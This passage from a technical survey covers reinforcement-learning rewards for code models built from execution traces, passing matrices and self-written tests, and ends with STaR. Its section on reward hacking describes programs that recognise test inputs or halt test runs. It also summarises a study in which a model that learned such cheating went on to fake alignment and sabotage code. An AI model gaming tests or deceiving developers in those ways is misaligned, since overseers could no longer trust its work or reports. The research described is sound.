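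In *RLEF* (2024), the model writes a program, sees error messages and test results, and tries again over several turns. The reward depends only on whether the final program passes a separate set of hidden tests. A program that runs without crashing therefore gets no reward unless it is also correct, and the model learns to make good use of error messages. As in Absolute Zero's program tasks, hiding the tests stops the model from tailoring its program to results it has seen.

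A model can learn little about where it went wrong from a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. Masud and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty with rewards based on running code. They recommend rewarding intermediate steps only as a supplement, and still judging success by the final test results.

### Rewarding intermediate states

An execution trace makes it possible to reward intermediate steps without a trained critic, at least when the task is to work out what a program does. The interpreter provides the correct final answer, as in Absolute Zero's output tasks, and the trace provides the correct answer for each step before it.

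This helps with a problem from Absolute Zero's training, where a model could predict the right output for the wrong reason. Here is a corrected version of the exercise's solution, with a check for short lists:

```
1  def second_largest(xs):
2      ys = sorted(set(xs))
3      if len(ys) < 2:
4          return None
5      return ys[-2]
```

For the list 6, 4, 8, 4, the variable `ys` becomes [4, 6, 8] and the program returns 6, the second number from the end. A model that overlooks that the program removes repeated numbers will predict [4, 4, 6, 8] for `ys`. The second number from the end is still 6, so the model gives the right output, and a reward based only on the output reinforces the mistake.

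Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turn the trace into questions. Some ask for the value and type of a variable after a certain line. After line 2, for example, `ys` is the list [4, 6, 8]. Others ask which line runs next. After line 3, it is line 5. A program produces these questions and their answers automatically from the trace, and the model has to answer up to ten of them along with the output. The reward is

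R = 2 · ((1 − α) · R_output + α · R_states)

where R_output is 1 if the output is right and 0 otherwise, R_states is the share of questions about intermediate states that the model answered correctly, and α sets their relative weight. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which reduces the formula to R_output + R_states. A model that gets the output and 7 of 10 state questions right earns 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. With the right output but only 2 of 10 state questions right, it earns 1.2. A reward for the output alone would treat the two answers as equally good.

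The state questions also provide a training signal when all eight rollouts in a group give the right output, a case that would otherwise contribute nothing under GRPO. If four rollouts earn 1.7 and four earn 1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the model learns to prefer the more accurate accounts of the run. The exact weight, α, seems to matter little, since the average result stayed within 0.2 points when Tang and colleagues tried 0.25 and 0.75.

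When the task is to propose an input, there are no state questions, because each valid input has its own trace. The reward is 2 if the proposed input works and 0 if it doesn't.

Tang and colleagues had a language model write training programs that use Python's built-in types and methods, starting with single calls and building up to nested loops and conditions. They ran the programs on various inputs and discarded those that crashed or took too long. They then kept only cases where the model they wanted to train, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, predicted the right output at most three times in ten. This left 119,358 examples, none of which needed a human-written answer.

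### What the state questions taught

Tang and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model on the same pool of programs. The table shows the average of seven scores from three benchmarks on understanding code, along with three of those scores.

| Training | Average | Output | Variable values | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
| Rewards for outputs and inputs | 71.4 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 50.4 |
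| Imitation of a stronger model, then the same rewards | 76.3 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
| Imitation, then rewards that include state questions | 80.8 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

Before the state questions were added, training made the model much better at giving the right output but not much better at following the program. Accuracy on outputs rose from 61.0% to 83.5%, while accuracy on the next line (last column) rose only from 49.7% to 51.4%.

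Training on states teaches a model to track states but doesn't make it much better at predicting the final result. The state questions added 4.5 points to the average, but over 90% of that gain came from the scores for variable values and the next line, which test much the same thing as the training questions. The three scores for predicting outputs rose by only about 1.4 points on average, and one score for finding inputs fell by 3.3 points. Each kind of question also mainly taught its own skill. Accuracy on the next line was 54.6% when Tang and colleagues rewarded only answers about variables and 74.7% when they rewarded only answers about the next line, but in the latter case accuracy on variable values dropped to 68.8%.

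The effect on writing code was smaller still. Tang and colleagues gave several versions of the model a second round of training, in which the models wrote programs and the reward was the share of unit tests passed, with tests taken from existing collections of programming problems. The average score across nine measures was 51.0 before any training, 53.9 after training on unit tests alone, and 57.1 when the model had learned to answer state questions before training on unit tests.

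The state questions account for 2.2 points of that 3.2-point difference. The better model also had more training overall, so a fairer comparison is with the version trained first by imitation and then with rewards for outputs and inputs, which reached 54.9. The trained 7B model beat the 32B model from the same family at understanding code (80.8 against 77.9) but not at writing it (57.1 against 59.0).

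### Checking the steps with print statements

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses print statements to expose a program's intermediate states. Another language model, GPT-4o, adds them after important assignments, after loops and just before the program returns its result. Running the changed program gives the true value at each point. The model being trained has to work through the program and predict every printed value before it gives its final answer, and each correct prediction earns a reward of 1.

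If GPT-4o accidentally changes what the program does, the example can still be usable, because the interpreter runs the changed version and the model is given the same version. The print statements never go inside loops, where they could produce thousands of lines. This keeps the task manageable, but it means no check directly catches a mistake the model makes inside a loop.

Wang and colleagues wanted a correct step to count for more if it leads to further correct steps. They compare each prediction with those of the other rollouts at the same point, as in GRPO, and then add a bonus of

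0.3 · rᵢ · (1 + the average reward of the later steps)

where rᵢ is 1 if step i is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, suppose that a rollout gets steps 1, 2 and 4 right and step 3 wrong. The first step earns a bonus of 0.3 × (1 + 2/3) = 0.5, the second 0.3 × (1 + 1/2) = 0.45 and the third nothing. The fourth has no later steps and earns 0.3.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method keeps reinforcing steps that every rollout gets right, because the bonus doesn't depend on the other rollouts.

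The study provides direct evidence that wrong steps can lead to right answers. The table shows the results on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. CodeReasoner is an earlier model of the same size whose training rewarded only final answers.

| Model | Final answers right | Intermediate values right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the starting model | 75.2% | 51.2% |
| CodeReasoner 7B | 85.6% | 63.5% |
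| StepCodeReasoner 7B | 91.6% | 80.7% |

CodeReasoner got 85.6% of the answers right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values. Part of this gap may be because CodeReasoner had not been trained to fill in printed values. But the gap also fits the ExecVerify result, where rewarding outputs barely changed how well the model predicted the next line.

StepCodeReasoner's advantage largely depends on having the print statements at test time. When Wang and colleagues removed them and asked for the answer directly, its average on CRUXEval fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0%. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 86.5% to 77.0%, against CodeReasoner's 77.7%. The model still beat most others, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it has absorbed the skill. But CodeReasoner does at least as well without any rewards for intermediate steps, so a more cautious reading is that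 StepCodeReasoner learned to make good use of a written-out trace. The trace improves accuracy, but someone has to add the print statements, and the model's answers become about 50% longer.

On three code-writing benchmarks, StepCodeReasoner averaged 64.8, compared with 63.4 for the starting model and 62.6 for CodeReasoner. The gain over the starting model is only 1.4 points, but the training included no practice in writing programs. CodeReasoner, which was trained on final answers alone, scored below the starting model, so that kind of training may slightly harm code writing.

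### Learning from the model's own failed programs

ExecVerify and StepCodeReasoner train a model to follow programs that it didn't write. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, use the programs that the model produces while it practises writing code. When one of them fails its tests, the model later sees it again, together with an input, and has to work out the last value that each variable takes. The reward is the share of variables it gets right:

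R = (number of variables with the right final value) / (number of variables)

For instance, given the faulty solution and the list 9, 2, 5, 7, the model would have to work out that `ys` ends up as [2, 5, 7, 9]. Asking only for final values keeps the answer short even if a loop runs thousands of times. About 40% of each training batch is such questions, and the rest is ordinary practice in writing programs, where the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

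Each failed program can become a new exercise with a known answer, so even a group in which every program fails is useful. The exercises change as the model improves.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues got worse results when they chose programs at random instead of using failed ones, apparently because the questions were too easy. Results were also worse when they prepared the questions before training or asked only about inputs and outputs.

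On three coding benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B averaged 57.8 before training, 60.9 after ordinary GRPO and 63.7 after CodeRL+. The gain was much larger for two models that ordinary GRPO had failed to improve. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 30.9 under GRPO but reached 42.1 with CodeRL+, and a 1.5B Qwen model went from 33.5 to 43.4. The extra questions may have helped these two models most because the models solved fewer of the problems and so had less to learn from the pass-or-fail reward.

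A simple linear formula, trained to predict the values of variables from the model's internal activity while it handled code, was more accurate after CodeRL+ than after ordinary GRPO. This suggests that the model was representing more of what the code would do when run.

The next table shows the three methods' coding results. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable.

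| Method | Programs that the model traces | Without state rewards | With state rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecVerify | new ones that another model wrote | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| StepCodeReasoner | existing ones with added print statements | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| CodeRL+ | its own failed attempts | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Rewarding intermediate states seems to add two to three points for models of this size and family. The comparison for StepCodeReasoner is the least controlled, because its baseline without state rewards, CodeReasoner, also differs in other ways.

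CodeRL+ would still need a source of tests for generated tasks. The interpreter can supply the value of every variable in any program that runs, even if nobody knows the answer to the task, but CodeRL+ needs tests to identify failed programs and reward successful ones. In this experiment, the tests came with 27,000 existing problems.

### Why accurate tracing may not lead to better programs

Other studies have found less benefit from traces, or none. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate more than 1.5 million program runs. The inputs came from a language model and from automatic variation, so this data also needed no human answer key. Training raised the model's accuracy at predicting the complete state after the next line from 10.6% to 96.3%.

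Even 96.3% accuracy per step isn't enough for a long program. When the model worked line by line, it needed 8.3 steps on average to reach the output of a CRUXEval function. If errors at each step are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 0.963 to the power of 8.3, or about 73%, which is close to the measured accuracy of 73.3%. Tracing still helped a lot, since a model that predicted the output directly reached 49.3%.

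It helped much less with writing code. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) cites the study as an example of accurate traces bringing only limited gains in code generation. Code world models are language models that learn to simulate running a program by predicting its state after every line.

One such model, described in *CWM* (2025), predicted 88% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it wrote out a full trace and 94.0% when it reasoned in ordinary language. So a line-by-line record isn't necessarily the best way for a model to reason about a program, even when predicting what the program does. Rahmani notes that CWM made substantial gains on software-engineering benchmarks, but its training included more than traces, so we can't tell from these gains how much the traces contributed.

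Rahmani also found that the CWM model was particularly weak on text, which made up 46% of the outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. The model made no mistakes in 70 cases that chained five simple operations on numbers, lists or other non-text data, but it was right only 25% of the time with five operations on text. A likely reason is that language models read text in chunks of several characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on what surrounds them.

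Long programs caused a different problem. In a test where the program repeatedly swapped the values of five variables, accuracy collapsed after 64 steps, mainly because the model miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. This supports ExecVerify's choice to reward answers about the next line as well as about variables.

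Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, trained three models to repair faulty programs, with or without a trace of the faulty run in the prompt, and tried several trace formats. No format was consistently better than leaving the trace out. The most successful one, which describes the run in ordinary language, improved repair by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. Tang and colleagues report that the earlier Self-Debugging study found something similar, with raw traces sometimes making repairs worse. A full trace contains more information than an error message, but much of it is irrelevant to the mistake.

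These results don't necessarily contradict the gains from ExecVerify and CodeRL+. Wang, Xie and colleagues gave their models traces to read, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had theirs imitate traces, whereas ExecVerify and CodeRL+ reward correct predictions. Both methods also train the model to write programs that pass tests. Rewards may work better than imitation, or knowing how programs run may help only when the model also practises writing them. StepCodeReasoner, which uses rewards but doesn't train the model to write programs, gained only 1.4 points over its starting model, so that training probably matters.

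Another, simpler reason to expect limited gains is that many programming mistakes are not mistakes about how code runs. Tang and colleagues present one example as a benefit of ExecVerify. The task was to count the parts of a text in which at least one character appears a certain number of times. A model trained without state questions wrote a program that required every character to appear that many times, while the ExecVerify model got it right. But the first model had misread the task, so even a perfect trace of its program would not have revealed the error to it.

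The same limit applies to the exercise about the second largest number. A model that traces code perfectly will predict that the faulty solution returns 5 for the list 9, 2, 5, 7. To reward the model for writing a program that returns 7, the developer needs a test with 7 as the expected output, and for a generated task the model usually has to write that test too.

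## Using tests that the model wrote itself

A model can write dozens of tests for the exercise about the second largest number, but some will be wrong, and the programs they check are also unproven. A correct program fails a wrong test, and an incorrect program can pass a test that contains the same mistake.

The developer can observe only which programs pass which tests. Researchers call a table of these results a passing matrix. It has a row for each program and a column for each test, with a 1 for every pass and a 0 for every failure.

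Suppose the exercise now specifies that repeated numbers count only once, so the answer for 5, 5, 3 is 3. The model writes five programs and six tests. Programs A and B are right. Programs C, D and E count repeated numbers separately and return 5 for that list. The last test contains the same misreading. Here is the matrix turned on its side, with programs that behave alike in one column:

| Input | Expected output | A and B (right) | C, D and E (wrong) |
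|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | pass | pass |
| 8, 4, 6 | 6 | pass | pass |
| 9, 2, 5, 7 | 7 | pass | pass |
| 5, 5, 3 | 3 | pass | fail |
| 7, 7, 2 | 2 | pass | fail |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4 (should be 1) | fail | pass |

### Three rules for choosing a program

The simplest rule is to choose the program that passes the most tests. Here A and B each pass five tests and C, D and E each pass four, so the rule chooses A or B. But if the model had written two more tests based on the same misreading, C, D and E would each have passed six, and the rule would have chosen one of them.

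Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, also count how many programs behave alike. They put programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and score each group:

score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

The right group scores 2 × 5 = 10 and the wrong group scores 3 × 4 = 12, so CodeT picks a wrong program. The rule assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. This is often reasonable because a program can be wrong in many ways, but both assumptions fail when the programs and tests share the same misreading of the task.

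Sampling more programs would not help. If 40% of the model's programs are right and 60% share the misreading, the two scores grow in proportion to 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so more samples only make the wrong group more certain to win. *B4* (Chen, Hong et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. With a fixed set of tests and more and more programs, CodeT's error rate goes to zero if right programs are common enough, and to 100% if they are too rare. Counting passed tests becomes more accurate with more right tests, but less accurate with more wrong programs, because each one is another chance for a lucky high score.

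CodeT helped a lot on easy problems but little on the hardest ones. With 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's Codex, it raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single final program from 47.0% to 65.8%. Using only the largest group of programs with the same outputs to choose the final program gave 55.1%. On the hardest problems in APPS, CodeT raised the share only from 1.8% to 2.2%, as one would expect if few of the programs were right.

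B4 replaces the simple product with a probability calculation. For each group, it supposes that exactly these programs are right and exactly the tests they pass are right, and estimates how well that explains the matrix. The score is

B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) · B(nₓ + α, N − nₓ + 1) · B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1)

The group contains nₓ of the N programs and passes n_y of the M tests. The other programs, which are wrong under this supposition, pass n₁ of their m₁ runs on right tests and n₀ of their m₀ runs on wrong tests. B is the Beta function, which here averages over all possible values of an unknown rate, such as the share of programs that are right. The developer sets α and β in advance. A large α favours big groups that pass many tests. A large β reflects a belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, since a program would have to make the same mistake that the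 test contains. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that this holds for most HumanEval problems.

The choice of α and β can decide which group B4 picks. With both set to 10, B4 gives the wrong group in the example a score about 52 times as high as the right group's. With α at 1,000 and β at 10,000, the right group's score is about 12 times as high as the wrong group's. The second setting reflects a stronger belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. This favors the right group because the matrix contains three such cases if C, D and E are wrong, but four if A and B are wrong.

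Chen, Hong and colleagues report that B4's relative improvement over the best simpler rule was up to 12% on average and up to 50% where correct programs were scarcest. More exact arithmetic seems unlikely to add anything, so any real improvement has to come from better assumptions or better tests. B4 simplifies the calculation by treating the programs in a group as either all right or all wrong. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, did the exact calculation. At the usual settings, it changed none of 2,421 choices on one collection of matrices and none of 4,035 on another. Across 80 settings of α and β, it changed 85 of 107,600 choices on the second collection, of which four raised the expected success rate and five lowered it.

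The same agreement can also be used to filter the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that applies CodeT's rule to a pool of programs and tests to discard the invalid tests.

### Comparing programs on random inputs

To compare programs with each other, a developer needs only inputs, not expected outputs. A program can generate inputs by the hundred without making any mistake about the answers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, use this to find one program they can trust as a reference:

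1. A model writes ten simple, slow programs for the task, because models more often get brute-force programs right than clever ones.
2. The model describes the format and range of valid inputs, and an ordinary program generates random inputs from this description.
3. All ten programs run on every input. For each input, ExeCRE records which programs gave the most common output.
4. A statistical method called Dawid–Skene estimates how reliable each program is.
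5. If the best program's reliability is at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected outputs of new tests. If not, the model has to make do with the example tests in the problem statement.

Statisticians developed Dawid–Skene to combine labels from people who make mistakes. It alternates between two estimates until they settle. One is the probability, for each input, that the majority is right, given how reliable each program seems. The other is how often each program is on the right side, given those probabilities. A program's reliability is then

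p₁ · a + p₀ · b

where p₁ is the estimated share of inputs on which the majority is right, a is how often the program joins the majority on those inputs, p₀ is the share on which the majority is wrong, and b is how often the program departs from it there.

Dong and colleagues use the example of a coupon to show the advantage of Dawid–Skene over a simple vote. The coupon is valid for orders of at least $25 with at least three items. Of seven programs, three are right, two wrongly reject orders of exactly $25, and two wrongly reject orders of exactly three items. On a $25 order with three items, all four wrong programs reject the coupon and outvote the three right ones. But the two wrong pairs disagree with each other on other orders, while the three right programs always agree. Dawid–Skene uses the results from all the inputs together, and rates the right programs as clearly more reliable.

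The correct programs would be harder to identify if all four wrong ones had the same bug. The outputs would then split into two groups, each consistent, and the same split could arise whichever group was correct. Dong and colleagues looked at problems where the ten programs included both right and wrong ones. Where all the wrong programs behaved alike, ExeCRE treated a wrong one as correct 10.2% of the time, no more often than where they varied widely. They take this as a sign of robustness. But those problems had an average of only 1.9 wrong programs out of ten, so the result is weak evidence about how ExeCRE handles a misreading that most of the programs share.

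ExeCRE, like SelfEvolve, revises programs and involves no training. Its main benefit is that it criticises fewer programs that are already correct. Dong and colleagues counted the problems, out of 182 from LiveCodeBench, on which each method criticised a correct program. With GPT-5.2, the average over five runs was 113.2 for TextGrad, in which the model criticises its own work in words, and 14.0 for ExeCRE. The final share of problems solved rose much less, from 69.9% to 72.8%, partly because a model can revise a correct program without breaking it.

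Part of the reduction comes from ExeCRE abstaining when it finds no program reliable enough to serve as a reference, which happened on 49% of the problems with DeepSeek-V3.2. The references it did accept were right 88.5% of the time with GPT-5.2 but only 50.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. These references would therefore be a poor basis for a reward with a small model, the size most training experiments use.

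### Turning the matrix into a reward

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the passing matrix for training. One model acts as both a coder that writes programs and a tester that writes tests, and training alternates between updating the two roles. The problems come from APPS, but training doesn't use the tests or solutions that APPS provides.

Before training, Fan and colleagues discard problems whose matrix has too low a rank. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none can be obtained by adding, subtracting or scaling the others. If every program passes every test, the rank is 1. The matrix in the example has rank 2 because it contains two distinct patterns. Keeping only problems with a rank of at least 2 reduced the 5,000 problems to between 990 and 1,396, depending on the model. A threshold of 4 left only a few hundred, and results got worse. The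 filter ensures that there is more than one group of programs to choose from, but not that the choice will be right. The example would pass the filter even though CodeT picks the wrong group.

During training, the model gives eight answers in each role. One of the three selection rules picks a group of programs, and every program in this group gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The reward for a test has three parts:

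reward = agreement + λ · (share of mutants that fail the test) + format

Agreement is 1 if a program drawn at random from the selected group passes the test, and 0 if not. Mutants are copies of that program with a small automatic change, such as `<` to `<=`. The format term is −1 if the test can't be run and 0 otherwise. The weight λ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so the tester first learns to write valid tests and then more discriminating ones.

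The mutants prevent the tester from earning the full reward by writing `assert True`, a test that every program passes. This test earns 1, because no mutant fails it. A valid test that catches eight of ten mutants earns 1.8 at the start of training and 2.2 at the end.

The published formula has a loophole. If a test has an absurd expected output, the selected program fails it, so the test gets no reward for agreement. But every mutant fails it too, so the test still gets λ, at least as much as the trivial test. The training code may well close this loophole. In the evaluation, one untrained model's tests were right only 17.5% of the time and its mutation score was 3.0%, which would be impossible if wrong tests counted as catching every mutant.

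The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's average score on the coding benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Own tests, written once before training | 31.1 |
| Own tests, written during training, but the tester gets no reward | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, choosing by most tests passed | 35.1 |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder with B4, two settings | 36.3 and 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with B4 adjusted on ten labelled problems | 42.2 |
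| The dataset's own solutions and tests | 43.2 |

Two versions of training the model against its own tests without a selection rule made it worse. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the tester staying weak while the coder improved. But both versions also rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so one wrong test was enough to keep every correct program from being rewarded. The lack of a selection rule may therefore explain much of the decline.

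The best result that Fan and colleagues report without labels is 39.8, a relative gain of 14.5%, or about five points. It came from B4, one of four selector settings. The other three gained between 0.4 and 1.6 points, and the average gain over all settings and three models was 8.6%. The best result may also be partly luck. The same B4 setting scored lower, 37.1, when it was also given ten problems with true solutions and tests to learn from. Extra correct examples should not hurt, so scores probably vary by a few points between training runs.

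Rewarding tests for catching mutants seems to be essential. When Fan and colleagues removed the mutants from the best version of the method, its score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above the untrained model's. But the mutants also had a drawback. On LiveCodeBench, the share of mutants that an average test caught rose from 6.2% to between 15% and 20%, but with three of the four selectors the share of correct tests fell from 84.4% to between 68% and 75%.

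### Selector drift

A selection rule that works at the start of training may not suit the model later. Choosing the program that passes the most tests works best when many of the tests are correct, CodeT works best when many of the programs are correct, and B4's settings are based on a fixed guess about both proportions. Training changes both, and Fan and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy selector drift. They tracked the share of selected programs that failed the official tests on 300 training problems. With the fixed rules, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose during training, and when it rose, more of the reward went to wrong programs.

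To fix this, they retune B4's two parameters, α and β, before every training step. They set aside ten problems with known solutions and tests, have the current model write programs and tests for them, and try 80 combinations of α and β. They then use the combination that most often leads to a correct program being picked to compute the rewards for that step. This tuning takes 2% of the training time, and most of the rest is spent running programs and mutants.

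This version reached 42.2, a relative gain of 21.6%. The ten problems also supplied some true rewards, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because the best fixed rule with the same ten problems reached only 37.4. It is surprising that ten problems are enough, since only eleven scores are possible and many of the 80 combinations must tie. Yet sets of 50 or 100 problems brought little further improvement, so avoiding the really bad settings may be enough.

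For all three models, the result was within about one point of that from training with the dataset's own tests and solutions. This is encouraging, but APPS's tests accept many wrong programs, so the comparison is with an imperfect standard.

### Training the tester with true tests or solutions

Two related methods also train a coder and a tester together, but each relies on an oracle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called CURE that needs true tests but no true solutions. The coder's reward is the number of true tests that its program passes. The true tests also sort the programs into right and wrong ones, which makes it possible to reward the tester:

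- If every right program passes a new test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any right program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

In the example, the test that expects 3 for the list 5, 5, 3 would earn +3, because all three wrong programs fail it. The test that expects 4 for 4, 4, 1 would earn −3. A test that every program passes or every program fails earns 0, so CURE has neither of the loopholes that ZeroCoder needs safeguards against.

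Wang, Yang and colleagues derived this reward from a formula for when counting passed tests ranks programs correctly. For each test, the average lead of a right program over a wrong one is

μ = p(1 − q₁) − (1 − p)q₀

where p is the share of tests that are right, q₁ is the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and q₀ is the chance that it passes a wrong one. If μ is positive, then with enough tests the right program almost certainly comes out ahead. If μ is negative, more tests make things worse.

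The values for a real model can be favourable even when most of its tests are wrong. Chen, Hong and colleagues based their simulations on an older model, CodeGen, and set p to 0.3, q₁ to 0.4 and q₀ to 0.1, which gives μ = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11. With 30 tests, a right program then beats any particular wrong one roughly 85% of the time. But eight of ten programs are wrong in those simulations, and a right program is less likely to beat all eight.

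CURE improved the code accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by 5.3%, and by 9.0% when the model wrote several programs and its own tests, then chose the program that passed the most tests. The trained tester could then provide the reward for training another model, which is perhaps more useful for generated tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues call the resulting gains competitive with those from true tests. A developer could therefore train a tester on problems that have true tests and use it on problems that don't, although it may be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

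*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) uses one model, the coder, to write programs and another, the tester, to write tests. The coder earns more reward when its program passes the tests, and the tester earns more when the program fails. The tester can read the program, so it can target particular weaknesses. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that this access would be risky if a single model played both roles, because it could write easy tests for its own programs and collect the coder's reward.

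A tester that is rewarded whenever a program fails its tests could write wrong tests. Code-A1 prevents this by running each test's input through a reference solution. If the test's expected output is wrong, the method replaces it with the correct one, and half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests were originally valid. When Wang, Yan and colleagues based the reward entirely on validity, the tester ended up writing trivial tests, and training became unstable when they based it entirely on causing failures. The method also saves tests that earlier programs failed and reuses them so that the coder doesn't start repeating old bugs.

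A 1.5B coder model averaged 51.2 on three benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 56.2 after training on human-written tests, 55.9 when one model wrote both the programs and the tests, and 57.0 with Code-A1. Code-A1's score dropped to 55.0 when the tester could not read the program, so aiming tests at the program's weaknesses helps. The differences were even smaller for a 7B model, which scored 70.4 with human-written tests and 70.7 with Code-A1. Code-A1 also needs reference solutions, which makes it unsuitable for most generated tasks.

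### How many wrong programs pass

All of these methods can still accept incorrect solutions. Researchers knew about this problem before they began training models on tests the models wrote. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that they reduced the false positive rate of a collection of competition problems from 62% to 4%.

The "false positive rate" here is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas the term usually means the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Li, Choi and colleagues measured it by taking 50 problems that a model had solved according to the tests and reading one accepted program for each. A rate of 62% therefore means that 31 of the 50 programs were wrong, and 4% means that two were. This share also grows as right answers get rarer, and for this collection the model made a million attempts at each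 problem. By the same measure, 60% of accepted programs were wrong on APPS and 30% on HumanEval.

The improvement came from two changes. Li, Choi and colleagues made new test inputs by randomly altering existing ones, raising the average from about 12 tests per problem to about 204. They also dropped problems that still had fewer than five tests beyond the published examples, or whose tests all had the same expected output, because a program could pass those by always printing "YES". To find the expected outputs, they ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 agreed. A generated task has no such solutions, so a developer can copy the random inputs but not this check. ExeCRE uses ten programs in place of the human solutions, but any of the ten may be wrong.

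More recent measurements suggest that models often write tests that are correct but catch few bugs, or tests that could catch more but are wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote tests for LiveCodeBench that were correct 84.4% of the time, but each test caught only 6.2% of the mutants on average, though several tests together would catch more. On a benchmark of real-world functions, which are harder to predict, Wang, Yan and colleagues found that the same model's tests were correct only 27.7% of the time, and 36.8% after training with Code-A1.

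Human-written tests also miss bugs, as the audit of software tasks in *Arctic-SWE* found on a large scale. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe a program meant to find all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to zero, without listing any set twice. It mishandled repeated numbers but passed both the human-written tests and the untrained tester's tests. Later in training, the tester began to write lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

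### When a model learns to satisfy the tests

A program can pass weak tests by accident, but training can also teach a model to pass them by cheating, which is often called reward hacking. The model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or one that stops the test run before any failure is recorded. Hidden tests make the first trick harder, but tests that the model itself writes are hard to hide from it, since a model that tends to misread a task or overlook an input can do so both when writing the program and when writing the tests.

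*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, examined whether the habit spreads beyond programming. The researchers gave a model documents or instructions that described such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code when working as a programming assistant, including code for the study itself.

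Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools. The researchers had told the model about the tricks beforehand, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. The model also didn't write the tests, which came with the tasks. Still, the study suggests that a faulty reward can do more harm than just lowering scores on programming benchmarks.

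Preventing the cheating stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other situations, and so did more varied safety training. A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to ignore what people want in general only when its cheating goes against instructions.

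## From filtering by known answers to rewarding the majority answer

An interpreter can check a program, but many questions contain no code to run, such as "What does a family pay for a $10 starter and four $20 main courses, with a 20% tip?" For such questions, developers have used agreement among the model's own answers in place of an answer key, an approach that grew out of an earlier method that still needed the key.

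### STaR keeps the reasoning that reaches the known answer

Models often do better when they reason step by step before answering, but worked solutions for training are expensive to write. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), had the model write them itself. They started with a large set of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples, and repeated this loop:

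1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. If the answer matches the known one, the reasoning goes into the training set.
3. If it doesn't, the model gets the right answer as a hint and writes new reasoning. If this leads to the right answer, it goes into the training set too, without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on this set, which means training it to reproduce the collected reasoning.
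5. The fine-tuned model starts again at step 1, until accuracy stops improving.

Without the hints, the loop stalls, because the model learns nothing from questions that it keeps getting wrong.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Model and training | Accuracy |
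|---|---|
| GPT-J, given worked examples but no training | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 73.0% |

In a second experiment, the model added numbers of up to five digits. It reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model that learned from sums without written steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, STaR scored only 10.7%, still above the 5.8% from fine-tuning on the answers alone.

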